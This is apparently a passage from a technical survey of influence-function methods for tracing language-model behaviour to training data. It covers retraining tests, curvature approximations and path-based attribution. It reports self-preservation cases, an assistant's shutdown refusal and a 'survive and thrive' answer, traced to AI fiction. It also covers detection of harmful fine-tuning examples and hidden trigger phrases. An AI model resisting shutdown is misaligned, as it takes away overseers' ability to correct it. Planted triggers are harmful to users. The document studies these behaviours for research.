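This experiment did not retrain models on altered data, so 0.612 does not measure accuracy at predicting retraining. Bao and colleagues chose conjugate gradient as the reference to save computation, and its solution is also approximate. The result for TRAK is especially hard to interpret because TRAK averages over several models and differentiates a different measurement. It could therefore disagree with one model's inverse-Hessian-vector product and still predict retraining reasonably well.

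The comparison roughly shows how much accuracy is lost by leaving out attention, as Grosse and colleagues did in 2023. Using only the MLP layers lowered the correlation by 14.5%. Bao and colleagues report this figure as attention's share of the total influence, but it matches the relative fall in the correlation, which is a different quantity. The fall could be larger or smaller on a larger model with more attention heads and longer texts.

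### Known relevance in fine-tuned models

The best-known negative result comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune the chat models Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. They tested the gradient dot product, LiSSA, and DataInf, which quickly approximates the inverse Hessian for such adapters. The baseline was RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representation of each one is to that of the query.

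One experiment mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of benign ones. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of held-out harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change. The table shows how often the example each method ranked highest for a harmful answer was one of these 20, with Llama 2 first and Mistral second.

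| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% / 82.5% | 29.2% / 35.0% | 0.1% / 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% / 82.5% | 40.8% / 35.0% | 0.3% / 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% / 92.5% | 52.5% / 7.5% | 7.3% / 10.0% |
| RepSim | 97.5% / 100% | 97.5% / 98.3% | 97.7% / 96.0% |

A random choice would be right about 8% of the time in the last column. LiSSA and the dot product did far worse than chance on Llama 2, which suggests a systematic bias rather than noise. One possible cause is that a few benign examples had very large gradients and outranked everything else, because Li and colleagues' formula does not correct for gradient length.

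The other experiments had mixed results. When the task was to match arithmetic problems with training problems of the same type, every method was right at least 94% of the time. For sentences expressing one of five emotions, on Llama 2, DataInf matched the emotion in 33% of cases and RepSim in 89%. The influence methods could usually find examples containing a hidden trigger phrase if the data had only one phrase, but with five phrases their accuracy on Llama 2 fell to between 26% and 43%, while RepSim's stayed at 100%.

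Li and colleagues propose three causes, and two of their arguments have gaps. They suggest that the Hessian of a LoRA model has so few directions with real curvature that its damped inverse is close to I/λ, which would make the Hessian-based methods nearly equivalent to a dot product. LiSSA and the dot product do give similar results, as this explanation predicts. But in a direction with curvature 10 and damping of 0.1, the correct multiplier is about 0.1, whereas I/λ gives 10. Even if few directions have high curvature, training gradients can lie mostly along them. The similar results may instead come from a poor approximation to the inverse.

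They also argue that parameter changes do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and benign fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of about 0.13 but had very different effects on its safety. The influence formula, however, multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the measurement, so two equally long changes in different directions can have very different estimated effects.

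The study's remaining explanation, that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, has more direct support. The influence methods' accuracy was unstable across checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high. The study is good evidence against using these three scores on LoRA models without further checks, but it did not test EK-FAC or measure the effect of removing individual examples.

DATE-LM, a benchmark that Jiao, Pan and colleagues released in 2025, also compares attribution methods by their performance on downstream tasks. Its fact-tracing data includes documents altered to make attribution harder. Good performance on DATE-LM shows that a method is useful for these tasks, but the tasks may not require it to predict retraining.

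### Filtering a property out of pretraining

Retraining can strengthen a relevance test by confirming that the relevant documents taught the model the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for pretraining, using GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could detect with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then scored a sample of five million sentences and, for facts, the removed sentences as well.

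The properties were four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts. For example, English speakers accept "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and "anymore" needs a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Filtering lowered accuracy much more for grammar than for facts. The largest model's accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, while accuracy on 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 261 facts met the condition for further study.

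#### Do the scores find the removed sentences?

In most settings, sentences with the property had, on average, more influence on the correct sentence than on its incorrect version, and by a wider margin than other sentences did. The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property varied more. With the best method, it reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", 51% for words like "anymore" and for questions like "Which girls ran?", and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the highest shares were 35% on the mixed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

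A word-matching search found the reflexives perfectly, because the contrast between "himself" and "herself" supplies the exact word to search for. It equalled the best influence method on the questions and did worse on everything else. For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone, as most users would, was not enough, and the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence was essential.

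#### What else ranks highly?

For grammar, most of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

For Wikipedia facts, only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Ranking errors may partly explain this. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date, and Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalisation, which favours a single mention in a very short text. But some of the single mentions may have been influential, because a model can learn that "Paris" is a likely answer without learning what it is the capital of. For less common entities, the filter had removed sentences that mentioned one entity as well as those that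 mentioned both, but only sentences that mentioned both counted as hits. The precision figures for facts could therefore be too low.

#### Which approximation works best?

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so the curvature correction seems to help in pretraining as well as in the small networks that Hong and colleagues studied. The eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC did not clearly help, although it had raised the LDS in the small networks.

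The study used one random seed per model size, so some queries may have met the condition by chance. It tested whether influence scores find the right kind of sentence, but did not compare the size of a score with the size of any change. Even so, it comes closer than the earlier tests to examining where a pretrained behaviour came from.

### Whether the methods agree

Methods that estimate the same quantity should produce similar rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA on five datasets. They scored 1,000 random documents for each model and dataset. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

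Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Even among the gradient methods, rankings that used the inverse Hessian had a negligible average rank correlation with those from plain gradient similarity. These patterns varied little across base models.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text embeddings. The Hessian-based scores were highly predictable from plain gradients, so Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on relative importance even when their full rankings are almost uncorrelated.

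That conclusion needs care, because the predictor can be accurate even when the two methods' rankings are negatively correlated. It is a logistic regression fitted separately for each query, with one input whose weight can be positive or negative. Its accuracy is therefore roughly (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two methods for that query, so an accuracy of 75% requires a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the correlation must be positive for some queries and negative for others. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace one method with another that needs less compute, because the replacement would sometimes rank the least helpful documents first.

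The comparison means that a result from one family of methods should not be used in place of a result from another. For instance, a search by text similarity may discard documents that a gradient method would rank highly. The comparison does not show which method is right, and two methods could agree because they share an error.

### Following the training path

All the influence functions discussed so far use the end point of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that they therefore cannot capture how an example affected the updates during training, or separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. An end-point method gives a document the same score whether the model trained on it in the first hour or the last.

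The alternative is to differentiate through the training run itself, which researchers call unrolling. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t updates change as example z gets more weight. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η and batches of B examples,

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ − (η/B) ∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and the last term appears only if the batch contains z. The last term is the example's new push on the parameters. The first carries earlier pushes forward, and later training shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upwards.

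#### TracIn

TracIn sums gradient dot products over checkpoints, which adds up an example's effect at each one without accounting for how later training changes it. In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature (ηH) is 0.1, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of a parameter change remains after 20 more updates, but TracIn still counts all of it. In a flat direction where ηH is 0.001, 98% remains, so TracIn is nearly right. TracIn doesn't need the Hessian, but it needs a new gradient for every example at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take ten times as much computation as one.

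#### Why the end point can be enough

Unrolling and influence functions give the same answer if training goes on for long enough under steady conditions. Suppose there is one parameter, the curvature c never changes, and every update adds the same push, −ηg. After many updates, the total is

−ηg [1 + (1 − ηc) + (1 − ηc)² + …] = −g/c,

which is the influence formula in one dimension. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version for training that converges to a local minimum with a suitably decaying learning rate. The result matches the influence function apart from a component in flat directions, which can depend on the path. It does not require the loss to have a single lowest point. On Concrete, a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training.

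The proof assumes that every batch is a fresh random sample from one fixed dataset, so any given example recurs throughout training. Language-model pretraining typically uses each sequence only once or a few times, and the data changes between stages. The theorem helps explain why influence functions can work in non-convex networks, but the objection about timing still applies to language models.

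#### SOURCE and MAGIC

Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced SOURCE in 2024. It reduces the computing resources that unrolling needs by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as roughly constant within each. The effect of many updates then has a closed form, much like the sum above. Because the segments can have different data and losses, the method suits training in several stages. Bao and colleagues note that SOURCE outperformed influence functions on BERT and GPT-2, but they could not include it in their own comparison because no implementation was available.

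MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates through the actual training run without dividing it into segments as SOURCE does. It works backwards from one measurement through the training updates to compute the influence of every training example on that measurement. Each further measurement, or query, requires another backward pass through training. Sindlinger and colleagues left out both SOURCE and MAGIC because the two methods scale poorly to many queries. An exact derivative also describes only one training run, and using it to predict the effect of removing a whole example is still a linear approximation.

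### How errors build up along the path

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*) tested the accuracy of SGD-influence, a related method that keeps the full product of later updates, which TracIn ignores. They removed one example from one update and repeated the rest of the run with the same batches. This takes out most of the training noise, so the result is easier to predict than that of a fresh training run.

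SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example therefore also changes the averages that later steps use. Deng and colleagues derived a version, AdamW-influence, that accounts for these changes. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and actual effects of removal for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

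| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

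Estimates that accounted for the optimiser used in training were more accurate in every setting tested. Most of the remaining error came from linearisation, which adds a small error at each update. These errors are larger at higher learning rates, and more of them accumulate when more of the run remains. For updates close to the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly on the MNIST networks, even at high learning rates.

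Pretraining combines fairly high learning rates with very long runs, so these results are not encouraging for first-order path methods there. Deng and colleagues tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters, and only with continued pretraining or fine-tuning. They also found a way to estimate the error in each score without retraining, which requires one extra Hessian-vector product per update. On the MNIST networks, the rank correlation between estimated and actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. Users could at least discard the scores with high estimated error.

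The same trade-off applies when selecting training data by influence. A score that covers more future updates includes more of an example's later effect but also more error. In one MNIST test, the best number of updates to cover was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### Error sources and remedies

The sizes in this table come from different models and measures, so readers cannot add them or compare them across rows. Several remedies also have drawbacks. For example, averaging over random seeds requires extra training runs.

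| Source of error | Measured size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | 5.0 for Bae and colleagues' small transformer, about a sixth of its proximity gap of 30.8. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 1B, path-based estimates reached correlations of only 0.28 to 0.67 with the right optimiser. | Predict small changes to the data, correct for leverage where possible, and use shorter horizons in path methods. |
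| Non-convergence | 61.7 for the same small transformer, on the same scale. | Treat the PBRF as the target, or follow the training path. |
| Curvature approximation | EK-FAC had a correlation of 0.61 with conjugate gradient in Bao and colleagues' test. For a ResNet-9, refining EK-FAC with ASTRA and averaging over seeds raised the LDS from 0.25 to 0.6. | Refine EK-FAC's answer with iterative steps. |
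| Omitted layers | Leaving out attention lowered the correlation with conjugate gradient from 0.61 to 0.52. | Include the attention weights. |
| Compression | Storing one pair of vectors per gradient matrix lowered LoRIF's LDS on GPT-2 by 33% to 41%. | Store more vectors or start from a larger projection. |
| Partial corpus search | Grosse and colleagues estimated that matching the top ten sequences from a word filter would take about 5 million unfiltered sequences for most queries. This does not measure how many influential texts the filter missed. | Scan unfiltered text as well, or index the whole corpus. |
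| Training noise | Averaging ASTRA's scores over models from different seeds often raised the LDS from about 0.5 to 0.6. | Average over seeds, and test by removing groups of examples. |

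## What has been found in base models

Most studies of large base models rank pretraining data without retraining the model. Researchers score a sample of the data for a set of queries, then read the highest-scoring documents. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 for four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments scanned at least 10 million sequences. Later studies have applied similar methods to mathematics, social reasoning and grammar, and the grammar study used models small enough to retrain.

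### How influence is distributed over the training data

For eight queries on the largest model, Grosse and colleagues took the 500 highest scores from a scan of more than 5 million sequences and fitted several statistical distributions to them. A power law fitted best for most queries, though a goodness-of-fit test rejected it for two of the eight. Under a power law, doubling the score threshold divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor each time, so extreme scores are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

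The paper reports exponents of 2.1 for a query about making paperclips, 2.28 for the shutdown refusal and 2.57 for the composition of water, and says that all three fitted distributions have an infinite standard deviation. That claim is right if the exponent describes the probability density. But the paper's formula uses the exponent for the chance of exceeding a threshold, which would make the standard deviation finite, so these exponents should not go into that formula. The water query is one of the two that failed the goodness-of-fit test.

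In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Influence may be more concentrated than this, because the measure ignores negative scores. If many small scores are noise that would cancel out in a full sum, counting only the positive ones overstates the importance of the other 99%.

Even so, no single training sequence had much influence. On the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries had a score above 1. An influence of 0.1 raises the probability of the completion by about 11%. If a model would give a completion a probability of e⁻⁶⁰ without the relevant training data, raising this close to 1 would take 600 sequences with an influence of 0.1 each, assuming their effects added up. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these completions from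 many examples.

They also checked whether the method can detect memorisation. For six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential training sequences always contained the passage itself. They then looked for copying in the AI assistant's ordinary answers, using training data filtered by word overlap, which should keep any copied text. They found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph.

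The famous passages also show that low scores do not rule out memorisation. The top score for the Tolstoy sentence was only 0.009, although the model had plainly memorised it. When a model already predicts a sentence with near certainty, one more copy can hardly raise the sentence's probability. The content of the top sequences is therefore better evidence against copying than their scores are. The search covered only part of the corpus, however, and could still have missed subtler forms of memorisation.

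### Matches become more abstract with scale

The most consistent pattern Grosse and colleagues describe is that influential sequences share words with the query for small models, but share its subject or kind of reasoning for large ones. The table gives examples from the smallest and largest models.

| Query | 810 million parameters | Score | 52 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI should trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains the phrase "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | An article on designing safe objectives for AI agents | 0.126 |
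| A word problem about selling hair clips | A legal text about clips that secure a lift | 0.411 | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| Binary search with meaningless variable names | Repetitions of the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | A binary search in Java with ordinary names | 0.015 |
| A deliberately false account of Canada's prime minister | An item about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | 2.570 | A satire about Brexit | 0.096 |
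| How people measure inflation | A textbook passage that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | Economics questions that name the same index | 0.055 |

The inflation query is an exception, because queries about simple facts often had relevant sequences at every model size. Some of the large-model examples ranked second or third and were chosen because they were interesting, but the sequences ranked above them were also relevant: a trigonometry problem for the clips query and program code for the binary search query.

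The large model's score is lower in every row, which is expected if it draws on more examples or already gives the completion a high probability. Taken literally, the score of 2.570 means one more copy of the Nickelback text would make the small model's completion 13 times as likely, but the linear approximation is probably inaccurate for a change that large.

#### Does the pattern hold for every query?

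Grosse and colleagues also had crowdworkers summarise six of the most influential sequences for each of seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The workers found most of the sequences relevant. But the researchers had told them that the excerpts might have influenced a chatbot and that some connections would be subtle, which may have encouraged them to find some. The workers judged only highly ranked sequences, so there is no measure of how often they would have found random text relevant.

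Their notes on individual queries are less consistent than the overall pattern. For the sentence about the first US president, four of the smallest model's six sequences mentioned George Washington. The largest model's list began with a text about the television series *Doctor Who*, and the only connection one worker found to the query was that both mention a "first" of something. Only two of the six stated that Washington was the first president. These lists include sequences that Grosse and colleagues usually left out as spurious. The top score was only 0.014, so small errors could easily change the order.

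#### Influence across languages

The effect of scale is clearer in a test with translated queries. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown and water queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the influence of the same sequences. Their influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. Shared words are unlikely to explain this result, which suggests that in the larger models English text could support an answer in Korean or Turkish.

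### Differences between layers

EK-FAC splits each influence score by layer, so Grosse and colleagues could compare layers. They averaged 25,000 scores from the largest model, covering the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries, and found that influence was spread almost evenly from the lowest layers to the highest.

Individual types of query differed more in which layers held the influence. For memorised quotations and simple facts, it was concentrated in the upper layers, which are closest to the model's output, and for arithmetic, programming and translation, in the middle layers. For role-playing queries, it was also mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers. The smallest model had roughly similar patterns, but no clear pattern for mathematics or code.

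They then ranked the top 10,000 sequences again, using only a third of the layers at a time. In one query, the assistant answers a question about its goals by saying that it wants to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". With only the upper layers, the top sequence was about companies that innovate fast enough to survive and thrive. With only the lower layers, it was about fake video and contained the word "superintelligent". With only the middle layers, it was an article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch.

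To save computation, earlier work often calculated influence only for the final layer. These results suggest that doing so would find shared wording but miss many of the more abstract connections. However, each layer's share of influence is only a rough guide to where a model stores what it has learned, because EK-FAC relies on approximations and the calculation leaves out the attention blocks.

### Reversing the order of phrases

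While reading the sequences for the first-president query, Grosse and colleagues noticed that a phrase such as "first President of the United States" nearly always came before Washington's name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote artificial training sequences about invented facts and computed their influence. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", with only the name counting as the completion. They compared several kinds of sequence:

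- Rewordings kept a high influence as long as they kept the meaning and the name came last.
- Without the name, influence fell to almost nothing.
- With the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", influence was much lower.
- Deleting the description from this reversed sentence left its remaining influence unchanged.

Deleting the description from the reversed sentence did not lower the sentence's influence, but it should have if the sentence had taught the model who was president. The influence therefore seems to come from the name alone, which training on the sentence makes slightly more likely in any context. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, showed the same pattern.

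Translation showed a similar effect. Most of the top 100 sequences for an English-to-Mandarin query had the English first. Grosse and colleagues say that reversing the order cut influence by at least a factor of ten, although the factor was only about four in the example they print. The Mandarin-first version scored 0.030 and the Mandarin text alone 0.020, so the English added little when it came second.

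They suggest that this happens because a transformer's lower layers represent the preceding words, while its upper layers predict the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the lower layers represent the name. Answering the query requires the upper layers, which have separate weights, to predict the name. Training on sentences that begin with the name may therefore do little to help the model produce the name when it comes later.

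Since the estimates are local, a model might still learn to connect the two orders over a full training run.

### The shutdown refusal

Grosse and colleagues print the ten highest-ranked sequences for the smallest and largest of their four pretrained models. All four models were smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that gave the refusal.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the first was a history of the Anglican Church in America after the Revolution, which said the church had grown used to "existing under their own authority". The second was a news report on Israel's governing coalition that said the government had no right to continue existing. Others concerned teachers of stock-market analysis, jobs at risk from automation, and spam comments about cannabis oil. These texts shared wording with the refusal, such as "continue existing" and "as long as".

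The list for the 52-billion-parameter model consisted mostly of science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being, often with some wish to survive. The first text was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the spaceship's computer, Hal, says that it enjoys working with human beings and asks why the crew cannot stay. In the second, a man dying of thirst in the desert faces a snake. In a separate search of texts filtered by word overlap, the top result was a dialogue between the body parts of a chronically ill person who keeps getting through bad days.

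Grosse and colleagues read this as imitation. Simple copying looked unlikely because they found no sentence nearly identical to the refusal, even though their word filter would have favoured such sentences. If the model had instead worked out that staying switched on would help it achieve some goal, they would have expected texts about complex plans to rank highly, and they saw none. Two other queries, in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, gave similar results. The large model's top sequences for these were almost all articles about catastrophic AI risks, some describing an AI that turns everything into paperclips. A model can learn from such articles how a misaligned AI is supposed to talk and behave.

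They call this only weak evidence against planning, because a model might learn to plan from a very large number of texts that each have too little influence to reach the top of the list. They therefore favor imitation partly because it is the simpler explanation.

A model could also learn different things from these stories. From the scene with Hal, it could learn what a threatened computer tends to say, or it could learn to represent a character who wants to go on living and to choose words that suit that wish. Both would make the refusal more likely, so the story could rank highly in either case. Telling them apart would require other experiments, such as changing the character's goals in the prompt and testing whether the answer changes to match.

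The scores also cover the entire answer and do not compare refusal with consent. At most, the rankings suggest that fiction and essays about survival helped a large pretrained model become able to give such an answer.

### Procedures for solving mathematical problems

People want to know whether the model copied, imitated or planned when it produced the shutdown refusal. Such possibilities are easier to separate in mathematics. If the model retrieves answers, the documents that rank highly should be specific to each question, but if it applies a general method, many of the same documents should rank highly for all problems of the same type.

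Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million 512-token documents from throughout pretraining for 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries per model. The reasoning queries covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both. Each model had solved at least 80% of a larger set of problems of the same type. The factual queries were split evenly between ones the model answered correctly and ones it got wrong.

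#### Which checkpoint supplied each gradient

Ruis and colleagues computed the document gradients and the EK-FAC curvature on each base model. For the completions and query gradients, they used a version that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, because it followed instructions much better. They left out the fine-tuning data and assumed that fine-tuning had no curvature correction of its own. The findings therefore concern how pretraining data affects a fine-tuned model's answers. Combining the two checkpoints is an approximation, and its error cannot be determined from the rankings.

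They also divided each score by the completion's information content, which is its negative log-probability under the model. Without this step, the scores for a long worked solution and a short fact would be hard to compare.

#### What they found

In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another problem of the same type with different numbers. This relationship was strongest for slope problems and absent for factual queries, each of which depended on a mostly separate set of documents. For most slope problems, several of the 100 most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in code.

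Relative to the information content of the completion, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts. The total influence of the top documents also varied less between reasoning queries than between factual ones. For a factual query, chance largely determined whether the sample contained a highly influential document.

The top 500 documents included the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual queries and 30% of the larger model's. They almost never included the answer to a reasoning query, or to its intermediate steps, even when that answer appeared elsewhere among the 5 million documents. For reasoning queries, code was far more common among both the most positively and the most negatively influential documents than in the training data as a whole.

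Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from pretraining and did not mainly retrieve solved examples. The correlations alone are weaker evidence for this, because problems of one type also share wording and layout, and a document that makes the model more likely to produce that layout could help with all of them. The slope documents strengthen the case because they contain the method itself. The claim covers only transfer between fairly simple problems of the same type, so it leaves open whether a procedure for slopes helps a model solve linear equations.

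To check the scores, they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained. Accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell more than when they removed documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports using the loss as a stand-in for accuracy. They did not repeat pretraining without the documents that explain slopes, so the effect of those documents on the models remains an estimate.

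### Scoring categories and tokens instead of documents

People who select pretraining data usually choose kinds of text rather than single pages, so Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty combined influence scores by category in *Capability Provenance* (2026). They analysed OLMo 3, an open model developed by the research institute Ai2, which describes the study in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*.

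OLMo 3's training corpus has about 1.26 billion documents, which an existing labelling system sorts by topic and format into 576 categories. Matlin and Chakraborty sampled about 5.68 million documents across all the categories, an average of nearly 10,000 per category. They estimated each document's influence on the model's answers to a benchmark and combined the estimates into one score per category. Single-document scores are noisy, but averaging 10,000 of them would shrink independent errors about a hundredfold. It would not remove a bias that affects every document in a category, such as a tendency to score long documents too highly.

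They compared two reasoning benchmarks, one about everyday social situations and one about school science, with two benchmarks of factual knowledge, one in social science and one in science and engineering. The social reasoning benchmark relied more on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads, while the other three relied more on expository text such as technical documentation. The social science knowledge benchmark had a profile closer to the science benchmarks than to the social reasoning benchmark, despite sharing a subject with the latter. Text rich in dialogue had more influence on both reasoning benchmarks than on the knowledge benchmarks.

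To test whether the influence scores reflected a causal effect, Ai2 made OLMo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. The model's score on the social benchmark fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category, so the influence scores had captured something more specific than the category. But unlearning changes a finished model. If the documents had been left out of pretraining, the model might have learned the same skill from other texts. Ai2 cautions that the results do not mean that adding literature will improve social reasoning.

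IF-Guide, a 2025 method for reducing toxicity in language models, computes influence for each token rather than for whole documents. Standard influence scores missed toxic training records that the token-level scores could identify. This is probably because a document's score adds up the effects of all its tokens, so an abusive sentence may barely change the score of a long and otherwise harmless page. Category scores are suitable for deciding the mix of a corpus, but finding rare harmful passages requires much finer detail.

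### Indirect evidence for grammar

The highly ranked texts about Hal or about slopes look relevant, but nobody has pretrained a large model without them to test their effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on models with 67 million parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues had found that many highly ranked sentences lacked the grammatical pattern being studied but could still help a model learn it. Dai and colleagues looked for such sentences and retrained the models without them.

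They trained five models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, differing only in their initial parameters, and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one they used pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The margin m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and the measurement is

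−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

This loss is large when the model prefers the wrong sentence. Its gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model has no preference, 0.88 when m is −2 and 0.05 when m is 3. The measurement therefore gives more weight to pairs where the model's preference is weak or wrong.

They ranked every training sentence with EK-FAC, correcting for gradient length. They then used hand-written rules to exclude direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon itself. Of the remaining sentences, they counted the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence. One example for the pair above is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence difficult.

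#### Retraining without the indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues removed these sentences and retrained each model from the same initial parameters, with the remaining data in the same order. For comparison, they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. In all five models and for all 15 phenomena, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing random sentences did. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by a word-matching search lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence.

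The sentences were also fairly specific to their phenomenon. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 points on the others. The effect on related phenomena, such as two kinds of subject-verb agreement, averaged 2.2 points.

For five phenomena, there were enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of those instead, and this did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. This does not show that direct examples matter less, because they were chosen at random, whereas the indirect ones were the highest-ranked. Direct evidence was more common among the 60,000 most influential sentences of any kind than in the whole corpus, although its share was below 19% for 14 of the 15 phenomena.

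#### What the sentences have in common

Shared vocabulary explained little, since the indirect evidence was only 15% to 33% more similar in wording to the test sentences than the random group was. Shared structure explained more: in the 11 phenomena that allowed the comparison, the indirect sentences met parts of the rule for direct evidence at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. The indirect evidence for related phenomena also overlapped more, by 11.7% on average, against 5.8% for unrelated ones.

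The rules for direct evidence are imperfect, and Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples the rules missed. The largest drops mostly came from phenomena that the models had barely learned, where removing data may only change how they respond to the benchmark's sentence templates. But a good benchmark score can also depend on a small part of the training data. The models scored 82% on pairs involving the word "only", and removing the indirect evidence lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

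The experiment tests whether highly ranked sentences matter as a group, not whether the size of a score predicts the size of the effect. Even at this scale, the validation required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours.

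## Influence in supervised fine-tuning

Retraining tests like those of Dai and colleagues are feasible in supervised fine-tuning, even for models with billions of parameters, because each run starts from an existing base model and uses far less data than pretraining.

The smaller dataset also lets a method score every example, without sampling or word filters. But Daskalakis (2026) notes in *Ambient LLMs* that fine-tuning on so little data leads to overfitting. This is likely to worsen the problem of low scores for examples that the model has already learned.

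### Responses and adapters

For a prompt x with a response y, the usual loss counts only the response tokens:

L(z, θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The prompt adds no term to the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write prompts. But the gradient still depends on the prompt as context, so the same response after a different prompt would get a different influence score.

Many fine-tuning experiments also freeze the original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a layer's P × M weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer uses W + BA. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, r = 16 gives 327,680 trainable numbers instead of 67 million. This makes gradients small enough to compute and store for a whole dataset. It also narrows the counterfactual, which now compares different adapters on the same frozen model.

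B normally starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first. If g is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for B is gAᵀ and the gradient for A is Bᵀg. The gradient for A is therefore zero until B changes, so the gradients of an untrained adapter give no information about its A matrices.

### LESS

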